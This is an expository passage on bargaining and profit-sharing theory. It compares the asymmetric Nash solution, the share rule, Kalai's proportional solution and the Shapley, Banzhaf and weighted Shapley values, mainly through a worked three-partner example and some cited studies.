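Without symmetry, the remaining axioms do not determine the bargaining weights. Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, state Kalai's result using a problem in which two people divide one unit of utility and get nothing if they fail to agree. The axioms allow any split of that unit in which both gain something. Once the split is known, say two thirds to one third, those shares are the bargaining weights, and with them the axioms determine the solution to every other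 two-person problem.

For two parties, then, the theorem assumes a two-to-one division of a sum of money and derives what the same bargainers would do in more complicated cases. Any justification for the ratio therefore has to come from outside the axioms, for instance from models of alternating offers in which the more patient party gets more.

Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, interpret each party's weight as its chance of winning a lottery, so the two weights add up to one. The winner becomes a dictator and takes the best outcome available without pushing the other party below its disagreement payoff. Anbarci and Sun require an agreement to give each party at least its average utility from this lottery. They prove that only the asymmetric Nash solution with those weights satisfies both this requirement and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

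When the partners are dividing money and have linear utilities, the lottery alone determines the division. If A, B and C have chances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 of taking the whole surplus of 150, their average gains are 60, 30 and 60. These add up to 150, so no agreement can give one partner more than its average gain without giving another less than theirs.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of the axioms. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) reports that Nash had some misgivings about it by 1953, and in 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that removing options can hurt one party in particular. Suppose a new regulation lowers A's highest possible total payoff from 210 to 120 and leaves B's and C's unchanged. The agreement of 120, 60 and 60 is still available, so the axiom requires the partners to keep it. B and C could reasonably reply that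 A can no longer ask for more than 120 and should now settle for less.

*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) proposes a weaker axiom, which applies only if every player's maximum utility is the same before and after the change. The cap lowers A's maximum, so the axiom doesn't apply and the partners may renegotiate. The solutions that satisfy the weaker axiom still use weighted products, but each player's utility is first divided by that player's maximum.

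*Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) derives the asymmetric Nash solution for two players without assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives. Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, holds that people notice a change according to its size relative to what was there before. Each player has a coefficient that measures how strongly they respond in this way. When both coefficients are small, the players arrive at the asymmetric Nash solution, with the coefficients as the weights. Relative changes are also what matter in the weighted product.

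### From the weighted product to the share rule

With transferable utility, the partners' gains can be any amounts, none of them negative, that add up to at most

S = v(everyone) − [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)]

where d(i) is party i's disagreement payoff. The weighted product rises whenever anyone's gain rises and nobody else's falls, so the best agreement uses all of S.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum:

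w(1) ln g(1) + w(2) ln g(2) + … + w(n) ln g(n)

Now move a very small amount of money, ε, from party j to party i. The sum gains about ε × w(i)/g(i) and loses about ε × w(j)/g(j). At the maximum no such transfer can help, so w(i)/g(i) must be the same number for every party. Call it λ. (The logarithm flattens as gains grow, so a division that no small transfer can improve is the best of all divisions.) Each gain is therefore

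g(i) = w(i) / λ

Write W for the sum of the weights. The gains add up to S, so W/λ = S, which makes λ equal to W/S. Substituting this back gives

payoff(i) = d(i) + [w(i) / W] × S

If each party's disagreement payoff is its stand-alone value, then S is the surplus and this is the share rule. The division by the sum of the weights follows from maximising the product, so it is more than a device for making the shares add up.

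For A, B and C, with their stand-alone values as disagreement payoffs, the formula gives the familiar payoffs of 120, 60 and 60. The weighted product of the gains is 60² × 30 × 60², or 388.8 million. Moving one unit from B to A lowers it to about 388.5 million, and giving each of the three a gain of 50 lowers it to 312.5 million.

The units of utility don't affect this result. If A gets three units of utility from each unit of money, the product is nine times as large for every possible division, so the same division is still the best. The derivation requires each party's utility to be linear in money, but the slopes can differ.

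### When someone does not value money linearly

Suppose two parties with equal weights divide one unit of money and get nothing if they disagree. The first party's utility equals the money it receives. The second party's utility is the square root of its money, so it gains much more utility from the first cent than from the last. This also makes it averse to risk, so it would rather have a quarter of the unit for certain than a 40% chance of all of it.

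If the first party receives x, Nash's solution maximises x × √(1 − x). In logarithms this is ln x + ½ ln(1 − x), which is largest when

1/x = 1 / [2(1 − x)]

and so x = 2/3. The share rule, applied to the money, gives each party 1/2.

The difference comes from the square root. In the logarithm, it puts a factor of ½ in front of the second party's term, exactly as a bargaining weight of ½ would. The Nash solution therefore divides the money as a share rule with weights of 1 and ½ would. Someone who saw only the final payments could not tell whether the second party had less power or was equally powerful but more averse to risk.

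The same thing would happen to C if it had no other wealth and a square-root utility function. Its effective weight would fall from 2 to 1, the gains would be 75, 37.5 and 37.5, and the payoffs would be 135, 67.5 and 37.5. C would lose more than a third of its payoff even though its bargaining weight and the partnership's earnings stayed the same.

The size of this effect depends on wealth. In the two-party case, suppose the square root applies to everything the second party owns. Nash's solution then gives the first party about 0.523 if the second party's savings equal the amount at stake, and about 0.503 if they are ten times that amount. The share rule is therefore close to Nash's solution when the amount at stake is small compared with what the partners already have.

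### Equal gains in money or in utility

Another way to extend the share rule beyond money is to apply its fixed proportions to gains in utility. Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) introduced solutions of this kind, in which all the parties' utilities rise from the disagreement point in a fixed ratio until no further increase is possible. Kalai's "proportional" refers to that ratio, not to division in proportion to stand-alone values. If utility is money and the ratio is that of the bargaining weights, the result is again the share rule.

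In the square-root example, the parties gain equal utility when x = √(1 − x), so x² + x − 1 = 0 and x is about 0.618. The second party receives about 0.382 of the money, and each party gains about 0.618 in utility.

Doubling the second party's utility to 2√(1 − x) affects the three rules differently. The doubled utility represents the same preferences, because the second party would still make the same choices between gambles.

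| Rule | First party's money | Second party's money | First party's money after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution, equal weights | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Share rule applied to money | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Kalai's proportional solution, equal utility gains | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.828 |

Only the proportional solution depends on the units of utility. It equates one person's gain with another's, so it needs a common scale, and without one the figure of 0.618 has no meaning. Nash's solution does not depend on the units, but it does depend on the shape of the utility function, so a square-root function and a linear one give different answers. The share rule uses no utilities. It counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, and so ignores how much either party needs the money.

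The disagreement is also about what utility numbers mean. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2012), Rachmilevitch describes two views that are central to bargaining theory. The first is that the numbers only describe each person's preferences over gambles and can't be compared between people. The second is that they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Nash's solution assumes the first view, and solutions based on equal gains assume the second. Both views lead to the same division when money is used as utility, so the difference between them is easy to miss.

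Shapley connected the two approaches in 1969 by showing that, with suitable weights on the parties' utilities, Nash's solution both equalises the weighted gains and maximises their total. Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights* starts from this result. In the example, the suitable weight on the second party's utility is about 1.155. Both parties then have a weighted gain of 0.667 at Nash's solution, and no other division gives a higher weighted total. Nash's solution thus also equalises gains, but at a rate of exchange that depends on the problem, whereas Kalai's proportional solution needs the rate from the start.

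An advantage of setting the rate in advance is that negotiating in stages doesn't change the final division. Kalai called this condition "step-by-step negotiations", and it resembles Moulin's path independence. Suppose the two parties first divide half a unit, then treat the result as their new disagreement point and divide the other half. The proportional solution still gives the first party 0.618 in total. Nash's solution gives it 1/3 of a unit from the first half but only about 0.274 from the second, because the second party is less averse to risk once it already has something. The first party's total is then 0.607, instead of the 0.667 it would get if they divided the whole unit at once. With linear utilities, the stages would make no difference.

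### When money cannot change hands

The share rule also differs from Nash's solution if the parties cannot pay each other. Qin and colleagues study two firms that sell the same product and agree on how much each will produce. At a price of p, customers buy 20 − p units. The first firm produces at no cost, while each unit costs the second firm 10. If the firms could pay each other, the first would supply the whole market at a price of 10 and earn 100. With equal weights and payoffs of zero if they fail to agree, each firm would get 50.

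Payments between the firms could attract the attention of competition authorities. Without them, the second firm can earn a profit only by producing at its higher cost. Maximising the product of the two profits then gives the first firm about 42.4 and the second about 11.9. The total drops to 54.3, and equal weights no longer produce equal gains.

In this version of the problem, the firms cannot randomise between agreements, so the set of available profits is not convex. Qin and colleagues prove that the weighted product still has a single best point in cases like this one, but in other cases it may have two. In their example, where the first player has a weight of about 0.56, gains of about 0.56 and 0.13 give the same maximum product as gains of about 0.21 and 0.44. Allowing lotteries would restore a single answer, with average gains of 0.56 and 0.44, but the loser of the draw might then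 refuse to honour the result.

### Unequal weights as copies of the players

Kalai offered an account of how unequal weights could arise among bargainers who are equally skilled. Replace A with two identical negotiators who both care about A's whole payoff, do the same for C, and leave B alone. All five have to consent to a deal. Nash's symmetric solution now maximises the product of five gains, in which A's gain appears twice, B's once and C's twice:

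g(A) × g(A) × g(B) × g(C) × g(C)

This is the weighted product for weights of 2, 1 and 2. Kalai showed that, for two-person problems, the asymmetric solutions are exactly those that come from symmetric ones by copying the players in this way. A ratio that is not a whole number needs more copies. For example, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 needs five copies of one player and two of the other.

The copies need not share a common interest. Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001), in *Replication invariance on NTU games*, distinguish conflictual from non-conflictual replication. If A's two negotiators competed for separate payments, and C's did too, each of the five negotiators would gain 30, so A's pair would still gain 60, B 30 and C's pair 60. Copying the players can also offset risk aversion. If two copies of the square-root party faced one linear party, the Nash solution would maximise x × (1 − x)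 and split the money equally.

According to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), this argument exposes a drawback of Nash's solution, because a player can often gain by pretending to be two independent agents. This is the same problem as A registering its business as two companies. Reading a weight as a number of negotiators is convincing when each of them can block the deal, as when two unions must both approve a wage agreement. It is much less convincing when the second negotiator exists only on paper, and it doesn't explain why C should count as two people and B as one.

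### What is missing with three or more parties

The asymmetric Nash solution in effect treats any one partner's refusal as the end of all cooperation. This fits Nash's two bargainers, who either reach a deal or don't, but with three partners, A and B can carry on as a pair if C refuses. The weighted product includes only the 240 that the full group earns and the three disagreement payoffs. It leaves out the 186, 84 and 30 that the pairs can earn, which the Shapley value, for example, takes into account.

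The amounts that pairs can earn can affect the calculation only through the disagreement payoffs. Suppose everyone expects A and B to continue without C if the talks fail, and to divide their 186 by the same weights. The three partners then divide only the 54 that C adds, just as they do when C joins last and A and B keep what they already had. C's payoff falls from 60 to 21.6, although its weight is still 2.

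If everyone instead expects A and C to continue without B, C receives 62.4, as it does when B joins last. Nash's axioms don't determine which pair would form after a breakdown, so the partners have to settle that before they can apply the formula.

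## How does the Shapley value reward contribution?

The Shapley value pays each partner the average of what that partner adds to the groups it could join. It therefore uses the amounts that the pairs can earn, which the asymmetric Nash solution leaves out. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to find what playing a game is worth to each player, a question that had little to do with dividing profits. Game theory assumes that people can evaluate any prospect they might face, and having to play a game is one such prospect. Shapley assumed that utility is transferable, that the players cooperate, and that the coalition values describe the game adequately. Because of the last assumption, the Shapley value does not use the power weights of 2, 1 and 2.

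### Six orders of joining

Suppose A, B and C join the partnership one at a time, and each receives whatever it adds on arrival. They can arrive in six orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 126 | 54 | 240 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 156 | 24 | 240 |
| B, A, C | 156 | 30 | 54 | 240 |
| B, C, A | 210 | 30 | 0 | 240 |
| C, A, B | 84 | 156 | 0 | 240 |
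| C, B, A | 210 | 30 | 0 | 240 |
| Average | 130 | 88 | 22 | 240 |

The averages, 130, 88 and 22, are the Shapley value. The joining orders are hypothetical and used only to calculate these averages. Counting them all equally removes the advantage of arriving early or late.

Some contributions appear more than once, as when A adds 60 in both orders that it starts. Shapley's formula groups these repeats. For n parties, party i receives the sum, over every coalition S that contains i, of

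[(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where s is the number of members of S, and n! is the number of ways to order n parties. The first bracket is the probability that the other members of S arrive before i and everyone else arrives after. With three partners it is 1/3 when S has one member or three, and 1/6 when S is a pair. A therefore receives 60/3 + 156/6 + 84/6 + 210/3 = 130.

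### The axioms and the dividends

Averaging over orders is easy to describe, but it isn't obvious why partners should accept it. Shapley's argument was that no other rule meets a short list of conditions. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the list in its usual form:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the value of the full group.
- Symmetry: two parties who add the same to every coalition receive the same.
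- Null player: a party who never adds anything receives nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined into one, each party receives the sum of its payoffs from the two.

(Shapley's own list had three axioms, because he combined efficiency with the null player condition.)

The proof that only one rule meets these conditions also gives a second way to calculate it, using dividends. A coalition's dividend is the part of its value that none of its smaller subgroups already creates. A single partner's dividend is its stand-alone value. A and B earn 186 together and a total of 90 separately, so their dividend is 96. The dividend of A and C is 24, and that of B and C is 0. The dividend of all three partners is 240 − 60 − 30 − 96 − 24 = 30.

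Each dividend can be treated as a separate unanimity game. In the game worth 96, C is a null player and gets nothing. A and B are interchangeable, so they get equal payoffs, and efficiency requires those payoffs to sum to 96, so each gets 48. By the same reasoning, every other dividend is split equally among the members who create it. By additivity, each partner's Shapley value is the sum of their shares.

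| Dividend | Amount | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| A and B | 96 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| A and C | 24 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 240 | 130 | 88 | 22 |

Dividends can be negative. If A and C could earn 120 together instead of 84, their dividend would be 60, and the dividend of all three would be −6. That could happen if A had too little time to work fully with both of the others. Each partner would bear 2 of the loss.

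Equal surplus division also satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, so the null player axiom separates it from the Shapley value. If a fourth party joined but added nothing to any group, equal surplus division would give it a quarter of the 150, or 37.5, while the Shapley value would give it nothing.

The value also has a property that looks more like bargaining. Roger Myerson showed in 1980 that, under it, any two partners would each lose the same amount if the other left. If B left, A and C would divide their 84 into 72 and 12, so A would lose 58. If A left, B would get only 30, also a loss of 58. A and C would each lose 22 if the other left, and B and C would each lose 10. Under the share rule with the power weights, B's departure would cost A 48, but A's would cost B only 30.

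### Why two-party examples hide the difference

With two parties, the Shapley value and Nash's symmetric solution give the same split if both parties value money linearly. A party that arrives first adds its stand-alone value, and a party that arrives second adds its stand-alone value plus the whole surplus. Averaged over the two orders, each party receives its stand-alone value plus half the surplus. If A and B were the only partners, they would get 108 and 78 under either rule.

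The rules differ once C joins, because some of the surplus then comes from pairs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Nash solution | 110 | 80 | 50 |
| Shapley value | 130 | 88 | 22 |
| Difference | +20 | +8 | −28 |

The symmetric Nash solution gives C a third of the 96 that A and B can create without C. With three partners, the Nash solution and the Shapley value agree only if all three pairs have the same dividend, for example if no pair can gain anything without the third partner.

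Dütting, Henzinger and Weber (2018), in *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically*, find the same split in a model of a seller who pays people for recommending a product. With one recommender, Nash's solution gives the same price as the Shapley value. When several recommenders contribute unequally, it can give prices that Dütting et al. consider unfair.

Suppose the seller expects to earn 10 without any recommendation, and that one recommender would add 30 and another would add 6. Nash's solution divides the surplus of 36 equally among the three, so the second recommender is paid 12, twice what it adds. The seller ends up with 22, less than the 25 it would have had by dealing only with the first recommender. Under the Shapley value, the recommenders get 15 and 3, half of what each adds, and the seller ends up with 28.

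### Why one average adds up and another does not

Every row in the table of joining orders adds up to 240, because the first arrival starts from nothing and the last brings the total to 240. The Shapley value is the average of these rows, so it also adds up to 240 and needs no normalisation.

Hart describes another way to see this, which he developed with Andreu Mas-Colell. They assign each coalition one number, its potential, chosen so that the members' marginal contributions to the potential add up to what the coalition earns. The potentials for A, B and C alone are 60, 30 and 0. For A and B together, the potential P must satisfy (P − 30) + (P − 60) = 186, so it is 138. The potential is 72 for A and C, 30 for B and C, and 160 for the full group. A's marginal contribution to the full group's potential is therefore 160 − 30 = 130, B's is 160 − 72 = 88, and C's is 160 − 138 = 22.

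Unlike the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value needs normalising. John Banzhaf proposed it in 1965 to measure power in voting bodies, and others extended it to games about money. It gives each contribution here the same weight of 1/4, whereas the Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The equal weights don't come from a common set of joining orders, so the averages need not add up to 240. Here they are 127.5, 85.5 and 19.5, which fall 7.5 short.

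The missing 7.5 comes from the dividend of the full group. The Banzhaf value gives each member of a pair half of the pair's dividend, but gives each member of a group of three only a quarter of the group's dividend. The three partners thus get 22.5 of the 30 that they create together. Dividing the remaining 7.5 equally raises each partner's share of that dividend to 10, so the additive repair gives exactly the Shapley value. This always works with three players, since the only dividend that the Banzhaf value doesn't fully distribute is the one shared by all three.

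If a null player joined as a fourth party, the additive repair would divide the missing 7.5 equally among the four and pay the newcomer 1.875 for adding nothing. Scaling would give a null player nothing, but it would pay about 71.7 to a fourth party that earns 70 alone and adds exactly 70 to any coalition. Van den Brink and van der Laan (2001), in *A Class of Consistent Share Functions For Games in Coalition Structure*, point out that the scaled version loses both the linearity of the original and the property that such a party gets exactly what it earns alone.

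*Axiomatization of a class of share functions for n-person games* (van der Laan and van den Brink, 1998) studies share functions, which assign each party a fraction of the total instead of an amount. Dividing the Banzhaf values by their sum gives shares of about 0.548, 0.368 and 0.084, and scaling the values first doesn't change these shares. The Shapley shares are about 0.542, 0.367 and 0.092. The share rule also divides by the sum, but it uses power scores instead of contributions and splits the surplus instead of the whole 240.

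Shares in two ventures cannot simply be added, because each set sums to one and the total would be two. Van den Brink and van der Laan (1999) explain in *Core Concepts for Share Vectors* that the shares in the combined venture should instead be a weighted average of the shares in the separate ones. The partners' stand-alone businesses can be treated as one venture, worth 90, and their joint gains as another, worth 150. A's Shapley share is 2/3 of the first and 70/150 of the second. Weighting these shares by the ventures' values gives A a share of 0.542 in the whole.

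The Banzhaf shares combine in the same way, but the weights are the sums of the Banzhaf values, 90 and 142.5. The 1998 theorem covers any positive measure of a venture's size that treats interchangeable parties alike. If the measure adds up across ventures, exactly one share function satisfies symmetry, the null player condition and this weighted form of additivity; otherwise none does. The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf shares therefore depends on how one measures a venture's size. Partners dividing money have good reason to measure it by the amount they are dividing, which leads to the Shapley shares.

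### Shapley values as power scores

Pant and Yu's advice to start from Shapley values when scoring power gives the wrong answer for A, B and C if taken literally. With their Shapley values of 130, 88 and 22 as scores, the share rule divides the surplus of 150 into 81.25, 55 and 13.75. Adding the stand-alone values gives payoffs of 141.25, 85 and 13.75.

A gets 11.25 more than its Shapley value, and C gets over a third less than its own, because the scores count the stand-alone values twice. A's score of 130 includes the 60 that it earns alone, and the share rule then pays A that 60 again before dividing the surplus. The fourth party earns 70 alone and adds nothing to the others' business, but its Shapley value of 70 would still give it 70/310 of the surplus, or about 33.9.

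The remedy is to subtract the stand-alone values from the Shapley values and use the resulting gains, 70, 58 and 22, as scores. These gains already add up to the surplus of 150, so dividing the surplus in proportion to them leaves them unchanged, and the share rule returns the Shapley values of 130, 88 and 22. The share rule therefore adds nothing unless the analyst then adjusts the scores for things that the coalition values leave out, such as patience or negotiating skill.

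When there are only two parties, even the corrected advice doesn't help an analyst compare their power, because their Shapley gains are always equal. In Pant and Yu's example of a platform and an app developer, each would gain half of the synergy, so the starting scores would be 1 and 1. The difference between these and Pant and Yu's scores of 5 and 1 has to come from other evidence, such as how easily the platform can find another developer. If the analyst included those other developers in the game, the Shapley value would reflect some of this. Pant and Yu also list the uniqueness of a party's contribution as a separate source of power. The Shapley value already rewards uniqueness, so an analyst who adds points for it to a Shapley estimate may be counting it twice.

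### A tunnel in Taiwan

Hsueh and Yan (2011), in *Contribution-based profit-sharing scheme for joint ventures*, applied the Shapley value to a contract worth 3,229 million New Taiwan dollars for a 5.5-kilometre road tunnel. A Japanese firm with tunnelling expertise had two candidates for a local partner. The table shows the estimated profits in millions.

| | Medium-sized local firm | Large local firm |
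|---|---|---|
| Japanese firm alone | 120.2 | 120.2 |
| Local firm alone | −5.6 | 94.2 |
| Joint venture | 175.3 | 218.0 |
| Shapley payoff of the Japanese firm | 147.8 | 122.0 |
| Shapley payoff of the local firm | 27.5 | 96.0 |

The venture with the large firm would earn more in total, but the Japanese firm would do better with the medium-sized one. The large firm could make a good profit alone, so joining it would create a surplus of only 3.5 million, compared with 55.1 million from joining the medium-sized firm. Construction partners usually divide profits in proportion to investment, which in the chosen venture was 60% to 40%. Under that split, the Japanese firm would have received 105.2 million, less than it expected to earn alone.

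Hsueh and Yan conclude that the Shapley split is fairer because both firms gain by similar amounts, 27.5 million and 33.1 million. This is weak evidence, because the Shapley value always gives two parties equal gains. The two figures differ only because Hsueh and Yan set the local firm's expected loss to zero when they calculated the payoffs, then measured its gain from the original −5.6 million. Using zero is reasonable, since the firm could decline the contract.

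The coalition values rest on a much more consequential assumption, that working together adds 10% to costs. Hsueh and Yan divided the project into civil works, tunnelling and indirect costs, took the lower of the partners' estimates for each part, and then added the 10%. On their figures, the venture with the medium-sized firm would earn about 453 million without this addition. If coordination added more than about 12%, the venture would earn less than the Japanese firm would alone, and there would be no surplus to divide.

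They also treated each possible venture as a separate two-party game, although all three firms wanted the same contract. The Japanese firm and the large local firm could not both have earned their stand-alone profits, because only one could have won the contract. Serrano notes that the standard model assumes outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from earning its value. Rival bidders can, so the 3.5 million probably understates what those two firms stood to gain by partnering.

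### How much depends on additivity

Of the four axioms, additivity is the hardest to justify as a principle of fairness. It has a practical appeal, since partners who run a restaurant and a catering business would receive the same total whether their accountant treated these as one venture or two. Hart also interprets it in terms of risk. If a coin toss decides which of two games the parties will play, each party's value before the toss is the average of its values in the two games.

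However, bargainers often link their ventures. A could refuse to sign the restaurant lease until B conceded on the catering, and additivity rules out any division that depends on such a threat. This is a serious objection to using the Shapley value to predict how bargainers will divide a surplus. It matters less when the aim is to measure contribution, because the threat changes how much A can get but not how much A adds.

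The Shapley value can also be derived without the additivity axiom. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the null player condition with strong monotonicity, which requires that a party's payoff not fall if its contribution to every coalition stays the same or rises. A party's payoff can therefore depend only on its own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

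C's contributions do not depend on the dividends A and B create without it, so C must receive the same amount if those dividends are removed. That leaves 24 from A and C together and 30 from all three, a total of 54. B now contributes only to the 30, so it must receive what it would if that were the only dividend. By symmetry, the three would then split the 30 equally, so B gets 10. A and C are interchangeable in the game worth 54, so they divide the other 44 equally, and C gets 22.

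Strong monotonicity is easier to explain to business partners than additivity, but it is also demanding. Suppose A and B become more productive together, and now earn 216 as a pair and 270 in the full partnership. C adds the same amount to every coalition as before, so its Shapley value stays at 22. Under the share rule with the power weights, C's payoff rises from 60 to 72. Partners who see themselves as sharing in one another's success may prefer the share rule's result, but they would have to reject strong monotonicity to get it.

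Because dividends are divided equally, each party's share also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose A splits into two companies that earn 60 together and nothing apart, and neither B nor C can work with one of them without the other. The dividend of 96 is then split three ways instead of two, so A's companies receive 64 of it instead of 48. Their total rises from 130 to 155, while B drops to 69.5 and C to 15.5. Dütting and colleagues describe a related problem: recommenders with several arguments for buying a product can gain by withholding some of them. They use a modified Shapley value designed to prevent this.

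### The cost of valuing every coalition

With three partners, the share rule needs four coalition values, while the Shapley value needs all seven. With twenty partners, the Shapley value needs more than a million. Computing power is only part of the difficulty. An analyst can reduce the computation by drawing joining orders at random and averaging each partner's contributions. The estimates still add up to the total because the contributions in each order do.

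In *Fair Division by Contribution*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026) call the Shapley value the "de facto standard" for surplus sharing. They use sampling to approximate it when a group divides resources among its members. If each member's output is proportional to the resources it receives, they can compute the exact values quickly.

In one of their examples, an agency has $200,000 for five research proposals that can each use up to $100,000. Each thousand dollars produces 10, 3.1, 3, 2 or 1 units of social value, depending on the proposal. The best plan funds the first two in full and produces 1,310 units. The weakest proposal adds nothing to that plan, yet its Shapley value is 40, because the average includes orders in which it is among the first two to arrive and adds 100. Someone who cares only about the plan the agency will carry out could fairly ask why those orders should count. The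 projects also cannot pay one another, so no allocation gives all five their Shapley values. The best that Bei and colleagues can guarantee each proposal is 72.2% of its Shapley value.

Sampling does not help when nobody knows what the coalitions would earn. If A, B and C have always worked together, the 186 for A and B alone is a guess. Lowering that guess by 30 raises C's Shapley value from 22 to 32 and costs A and B 5 each. The partners therefore have opposing interests in the estimate, and may have private information about it. Dütting and colleagues prove that no pricing mechanism in their model gives the seller a reason to be truthful, because the seller can always keep more by understating what the recommendations are worth. The share rule avoids disputes over what the pairs can earn because it doesn't use those figures, but the partners then have to agree on the weights.

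## Can bargaining power be built into the Shapley value?

Partners who have agreed on bargaining weights and know what each pair could earn can use both in the weighted Shapley value. It starts from the same dividends as the ordinary Shapley value, but splits each one in proportion to the members' weights instead of equally. Shapley proposed it in his 1953 doctoral thesis for players who differ in ways that the coalition values don't reflect, such as bargaining ability. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, extended it to weights of zero and found axioms that lead to it.

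Write w(S) for the combined weight of the members of S. Party i receives the sum, over every coalition S that contains i, of

[w(i) / w(S)] × dividend of S

If A, B and C have weights of 2, 1 and 2, A and B split their dividend of 96 two to one, and A and C split theirs equally.

| Dividend | Amount | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
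| A and B | 96 | 64 | 32 | 0 |
| A and C | 24 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 30 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 240 | 148 | 68 | 24 |

### One normalisation or several

The share rule normalises the weights once, over all three partners, so C gets 2/5 of the whole surplus, or 60. The weighted Shapley value normalises them within each coalition, so C gets nothing from the 96 that A and B create without it, half of the 24 that it creates with A, and 2/5 of the 30 that needs all three, for a total of 24. Compared with the share rule, C loses 38.4 on A and B's dividend and gains 2.4 on its own dividend with A.

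A party's weight therefore gives it a claim on every gain in the partnership under the share rule, but only on the gains it helps to create under the weighted Shapley value. However large C's weight, the weighted Shapley value could not raise its payoff to 60. C would get at most the 24 and the 30, or 54 in all, which is its marginal contribution to the full group.

C's power also adds little to its payoff at these weights. Moving from equal weights to 2, 1 and 2 raises C's payoff from 22 to 24, whereas under surplus division the same change raises it from 50 to 60. The gain is small because C is only as strong as A, and although C is stronger than B, the two create nothing as a pair.

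The two rules give the same payoffs when only the full group creates a surplus, because there is then just one dividend to split. If no pair gained anything by cooperating, both would give 120, 60 and 60. With three partners, the rules agree in only one other case, when each pair's dividend is proportional to the pair's combined weight. Here the dividends of A and B, A and C, and B and C would have to be in the ratio 3 to 4 to 3, but they are 96, 24 and 0.

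The table lists the payoffs of A, B and C under the rules discussed so far. The Nash solutions assume that everyone values money linearly and gets their stand-alone value if the talks fail.

| Rule | Uses the power weights | Uses what pairs earn | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division of the whole | No | No | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Division of the whole by weight | Yes | No | 96 | 48 | 96 |
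| Equal surplus division, symmetric Nash solution | No | No | 110 | 80 | 50 |
| Share rule, asymmetric Nash solution | Yes | No | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Proportional division | No | No | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Marginal contributions, scaled | No | Yes | 120 | 89.1 | 30.9 |
| Marginal contributions, reduced equally | No | Yes | 150 | 96 | −6 |
| Marginal contributions, reduced by weight | Yes | Yes | 138 | 120 | −18 |
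| Share rule with net marginal contributions as weights | No | Yes | 128.2 | 87.3 | 24.5 |
| Banzhaf value, scaled | No | Yes | 131.6 | 88.3 | 20.1 |
| Shapley value | No | Yes | 130 | 88 | 22 |
| Weighted Shapley value | Yes | Yes | 148 | 68 | 24 |

C never gets more than 30.9 under a rule that uses what the pairs earn. Under the other rules it gets at least 50, except under proportional division, which gives it nothing. C would therefore gain more by persuading its partners to ignore what the pairs earn than from any plausible increase in its weight.

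### Orders of joining with unequal chances

The weighted Shapley value is also an average over orders of joining, but the orders are no longer equally likely. Kalai and Samet draw the order from last to first, choosing each partner from those remaining with probability proportional to the partner's weight. C is last with probability 2/5, and A is then second with probability 2/3, so the order B, A, C has probability 4/15.

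*On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) describes an equivalent draw for whole-number weights. An urn holds five slips, two with A's name, one with B's and two with C's, and all five are drawn one by one. A partner joins when the last slip with its name comes out. The 30 distinguishable sequences of slips are equally likely.

| Order of joining | Sequences out of 30 | A adds | B adds | C adds |
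|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 60 | 126 | 54 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 60 | 156 | 24 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 156 | 30 | 54 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 210 | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 84 | 156 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 210 | 30 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 148 | 68 | 24 |

B, who has one slip, comes first in 16 of the 30 sequences and last in only 6. Extra weight makes a partner arrive later on average, which helps A, B and C because each of them adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

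Skoda and Venel (2023), in *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games*, tell the story in reverse, with the partners leaving a room one at a time. The first to leave takes what its departure costs the group, and those who remain repeat the procedure. C leaves first with probability 2/5 and takes 54. If B leaves first, with probability 1/5, C can expect 12 from its partnership with A, and if A leaves first, C gets nothing. The average is 21.6 + 2.4 + 0 = 24. (Skoda and Venel use this recursion to find conditions under which no subgroup would do better by itself.)

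### Zero weights and priority

The formula still works if only one weight is zero. If C's weight were zero, A and B would take every dividend that C helps to create, and the payoffs would be 168, 72 and 0. But if B and C both had zero weight, the formula would divide zero by zero for any gain they made as a pair.

Kalai and Samet avoid this by sorting the parties into ranked priority classes, with positive weights inside each class. Only the members of the highest class present in a coalition share its dividend. If A is in the upper class, and B and C are in the lower one with weights of 1 and 2, A takes every shared dividend and the payoffs are 210, 30 and 0. If B and C could earn 45 together instead of 30, their dividend would be 15. B would get 5 of it and C would get 10, because A is not part of that coalition.

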